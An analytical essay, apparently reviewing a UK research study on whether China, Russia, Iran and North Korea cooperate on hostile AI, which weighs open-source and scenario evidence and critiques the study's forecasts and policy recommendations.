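The researchers reviewed academic and "grey" literature, which includes government and think-tank reports, and searched open sources for case studies of collaboration. They also ran an exercise in which government and academic experts generated scenarios. DIGIT reported that they found "early indications" of cooperation on AI between pairs of states, but no direct evidence of multilateral cooperation within the group. They described China as one of the world's most capable AI states. It was using its relationship with Russia to signal intent and innovation, and also appeared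 to be expanding its security and technology ties with countries outside the group.

Hughes said the research "provides evidence on contemporary bilateral and multilateral cooperation on hostile AI". The finding itself is more cautious and better reflects what the team learned. Her description alone could suggest that the team had found the four states working together.

Other research supports that caution. *CRINK Security Ties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that military and security cooperation had accelerated sharply since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but only between two or three of the states at a time. It found no official cooperation among all four, although Chinese, Iranian and North Korean actors had each supported Russia's war. Chivvis and Keating (2024), in *Cooperation Between China, Iran, North Korea, and Russia*, called the states "far from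 a coherent bloc" and argued that they largely threaten the United States independently of one another.

The lack of a four-way pact may matter less than it seems. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Axis of Autocracy* (2025) argued that the partnerships, though short of a traditional alliance, let each state act in ways it could not sustain alone. Technology can also spread through a chain of separate deals. If China sells components to Iran and Iran sells drones to Russia, Russia gains from both sales without a three-way agreement.

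The CETaS researchers looked at three areas in which the states might share hostile AI capabilities: information warfare, offensive cyber operations and military technology. The public evidence is strongest for military technology. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, reported that Russia had benefited from Chinese dual-use components for AI-enabled weapons and from AI-enhanced Iranian drones. It also described partnerships between Chinese manufacturers and Iranian drone units. China, Iran and North Korea were also studying how both sides in Ukraine used such weapons, which they could do without cooperating.

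Military technology may not be where the four cooperate most. Investigators can take apart a captured drone and find out where its parts came from, but one government can send another a hacking tool or a model for writing propaganda without leaving any public trace. An open-source study is likely to miss much of the cooperation in cyber operations and information warfare. It may also overstate some of the cooperation it finds, since states often announce joint projects that achieve little, and China had reasons to advertise its ties with Russia.

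### What the evidence can forecast

Open-source cases can show that two states have begun to work together, but not how fast the relationship will grow, particularly when the researchers looked for examples of cooperation and had no comparable sample of failed deals. Scenario exercises help officials think through events they might otherwise dismiss, but an expert's ability to imagine a four-way AI programme is poor evidence of how likely one is.

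CEPA (2026), a US think tank, argues that unlikely scenarios should still be taken seriously. Thousands of North Korean troops have fought alongside Russians, and North Korea supplied roughly half of the artillery ammunition Russia used in Ukraine in the second half of 2025. CEPA argues that few people would have believed either was possible a few years ago. This is a fair warning against assuming that the four will stay as far apart as they are now, but CEPA chose surprises that came true and doesn't say how many equally striking predictions failed. The CETaS evidence is enough to justify watching for closer cooperation on AI, but not to estimate when it will happen or how likely it is.

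The researchers advise the government to disrupt hostile AI cooperation, make the UK more resilient and build trusted partnerships. Resilience is the safest choice on this evidence, because better defences against cyberattacks would be useful even if the four states never worked together. The value of disruption depends much more on whether the forecast is right. To break up a partnership, officials need to know who is supplying what to whom, which they can rarely learn from open sources.

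The researchers also want future work to identify vulnerabilities, define unacceptable "red lines" in hostile AI cooperation, and monitor early signs such as talent exchange programmes. A red line will deter nobody unless the UK and its allies have decided how they would respond if a state crossed it. Exchanges of students and scientists are common between friendly states, so a new programme between Russia and China would mean little by itself. A sudden rise in exchanges between military AI laboratories would be much stronger evidence, but detecting it would require records of earlier exchanges.
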